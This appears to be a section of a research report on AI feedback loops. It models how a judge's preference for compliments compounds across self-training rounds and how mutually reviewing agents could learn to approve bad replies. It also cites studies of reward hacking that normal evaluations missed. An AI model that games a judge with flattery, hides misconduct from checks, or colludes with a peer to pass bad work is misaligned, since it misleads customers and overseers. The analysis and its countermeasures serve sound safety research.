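A small bias can grow when a model produces new data, labels it and trains on it again. Suppose 10% of the agent's replies open with a compliment, the judge scores them 0.2 higher than equally useful replies without one, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.2. Under the penalised objective from Liu and colleagues, the best policy multiplies the odds of a compliment by $e^{0.2/0.2} \approx 2.72$. The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.30, so 23% of replies now open with a compliment.

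The next round depends on the reference policy. If the company keeps the original one, the best share is still 23%. If each round starts from the last policy and measures the penalty from there, the odds multiply again:

| Round | Share of compliments, original reference | Share of compliments, last policy as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 23% | 45% |
| 3 | 23% | 69% |
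| 5 | 23% | 94% |

With a bonus $b$, the odds after $n$ rounds are

$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times e^{nb/\beta}$$

Three rounds with $\beta = 0.2$ therefore have the same effect as one round with $\beta \approx 0.07$, so the company has effectively cut the penalty to a third even though each round looks cautious.

This calculation assumes that the judge stays the same. If the model judges itself, its preferences may change too. If the bonus for compliments rose from 0.2 to 0.3 and then 0.45 as they became more familiar, their share would reach 93% after three rounds instead of 69%. The same process also amplifies real improvements, so a rising score doesn't show whether the model is improving or adding more compliments.

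The second training round in the work by Magistrali and colleagues is the closest experimental evidence here. The trained models wrote new sequences, and the same biased judge labelled them. With imitation of the preferred sequences, the gap between models trained on normal and reversed choices grew by 42% to 65%, depending on the animal. With DPO, it shrank by 28% to 87%. Repetition can therefore strengthen a bias, but doesn't always. The experiment used a fixed judge separate from the learner, so it didn't test a model that judges itself.

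The company can keep the original reference policy, but this also limits useful changes. It can also add outside judgements in every round. If supervisors who don't care about compliments supply half the reward, the bonus falls to 0.1 and the share after three rounds is 33%. Tracking how often common phrases appear takes little effort and would reveal the trend early if the company compares each new policy with the first one as well as the previous one.

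### Agents that approve of each other

Two agents that judge each other's work could learn to approve everything. Suppose the company has two agents review each other's replies, and both get a reward of 1 for every reply that passes. If 70% of the replies are good, the agents average 0.7 per reply when they review carefully. They can raise that to 1 by approving everything, but then the bad replies reach customers.

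Separate rewards make it harder for agents to learn to be lenient with each other. If each agent earns reward only when the other approves its work, it gains nothing directly from being lenient. Leniency becomes worthwhile if the other agent can see the verdict and be lenient in return.

The evidence for this risk is indirect. Agents settled on shared names in the games run by Ashery and colleagues, and agents trained with a partner drifted away from ordinary language. The medical judges' preference for their own answers suggests two copies of one model might start out too generous to each other. But none of these experiments trained agents to review each other's work, so they don't show that agents would learn to approve bad replies.

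If the pass rate rises but supervisors' ratings of the same replies don't improve, that would suggest mutual approval. The company could discourage it by having supervisors check a share $a$ of approved replies and deducting $P$ for each bad one they find. Approving a bad reply then earns $1 - aP$ on average, compared with 0 for rejecting it. If supervisors check 5% of approvals, the deduction has to be more than 20 for rejecting to earn more. If they recognise only half of the bad replies they check, it has to be more than 40.

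Very large deductions cause a different problem, because agents would reject many good replies that should reach customers. With a deduction of 200 and perfect checks on 5% of approvals, an agent earns more by rejecting any reply that has over a 10% chance of being bad. Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with supervisors on a random sample would be better, because it penalises unfair rejections as well as lenient approvals.

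### Whether these faults are easier to find than human ones

Some developers might accept an AI judge's faults because they can measure them, whereas human raters' faults are harder to audit. This argument is strong in the case of position bias, which developers can measure in a judge without human labels. A person who sees the same pair twice may remember their first answer, so testing people for this bias takes more raters or a long delay. A fixed judge also doesn't get tired, so its test results stay valid until the model or prompt changes.

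The argument is weaker for other biases. Length bias is also easy to measure, yet it remains common in judges from 2026. Measuring self-preference in *PRIMEAPE* required human labels, so any bias in those labels affects the audit. Human faults can also be tested. Sharma and colleagues found the preference for agreement in comparisons that people had already made.

Evidence on the spread of reward hacking suggests that faults caused by entity feedback can also be hard to find. Qi and colleagues' model looked well behaved in ordinary evaluations, and revealing its misconduct required detailed simulations in which it could gain by cheating. Kim and Choi similarly warn that checking a judge's average behaviour can miss a hidden trait, because only a tiny part of the score carries it. None of these studies measured how hard it would be to find equally subtle faults in human raters, so they can't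 establish that human feedback is harder to audit overall.
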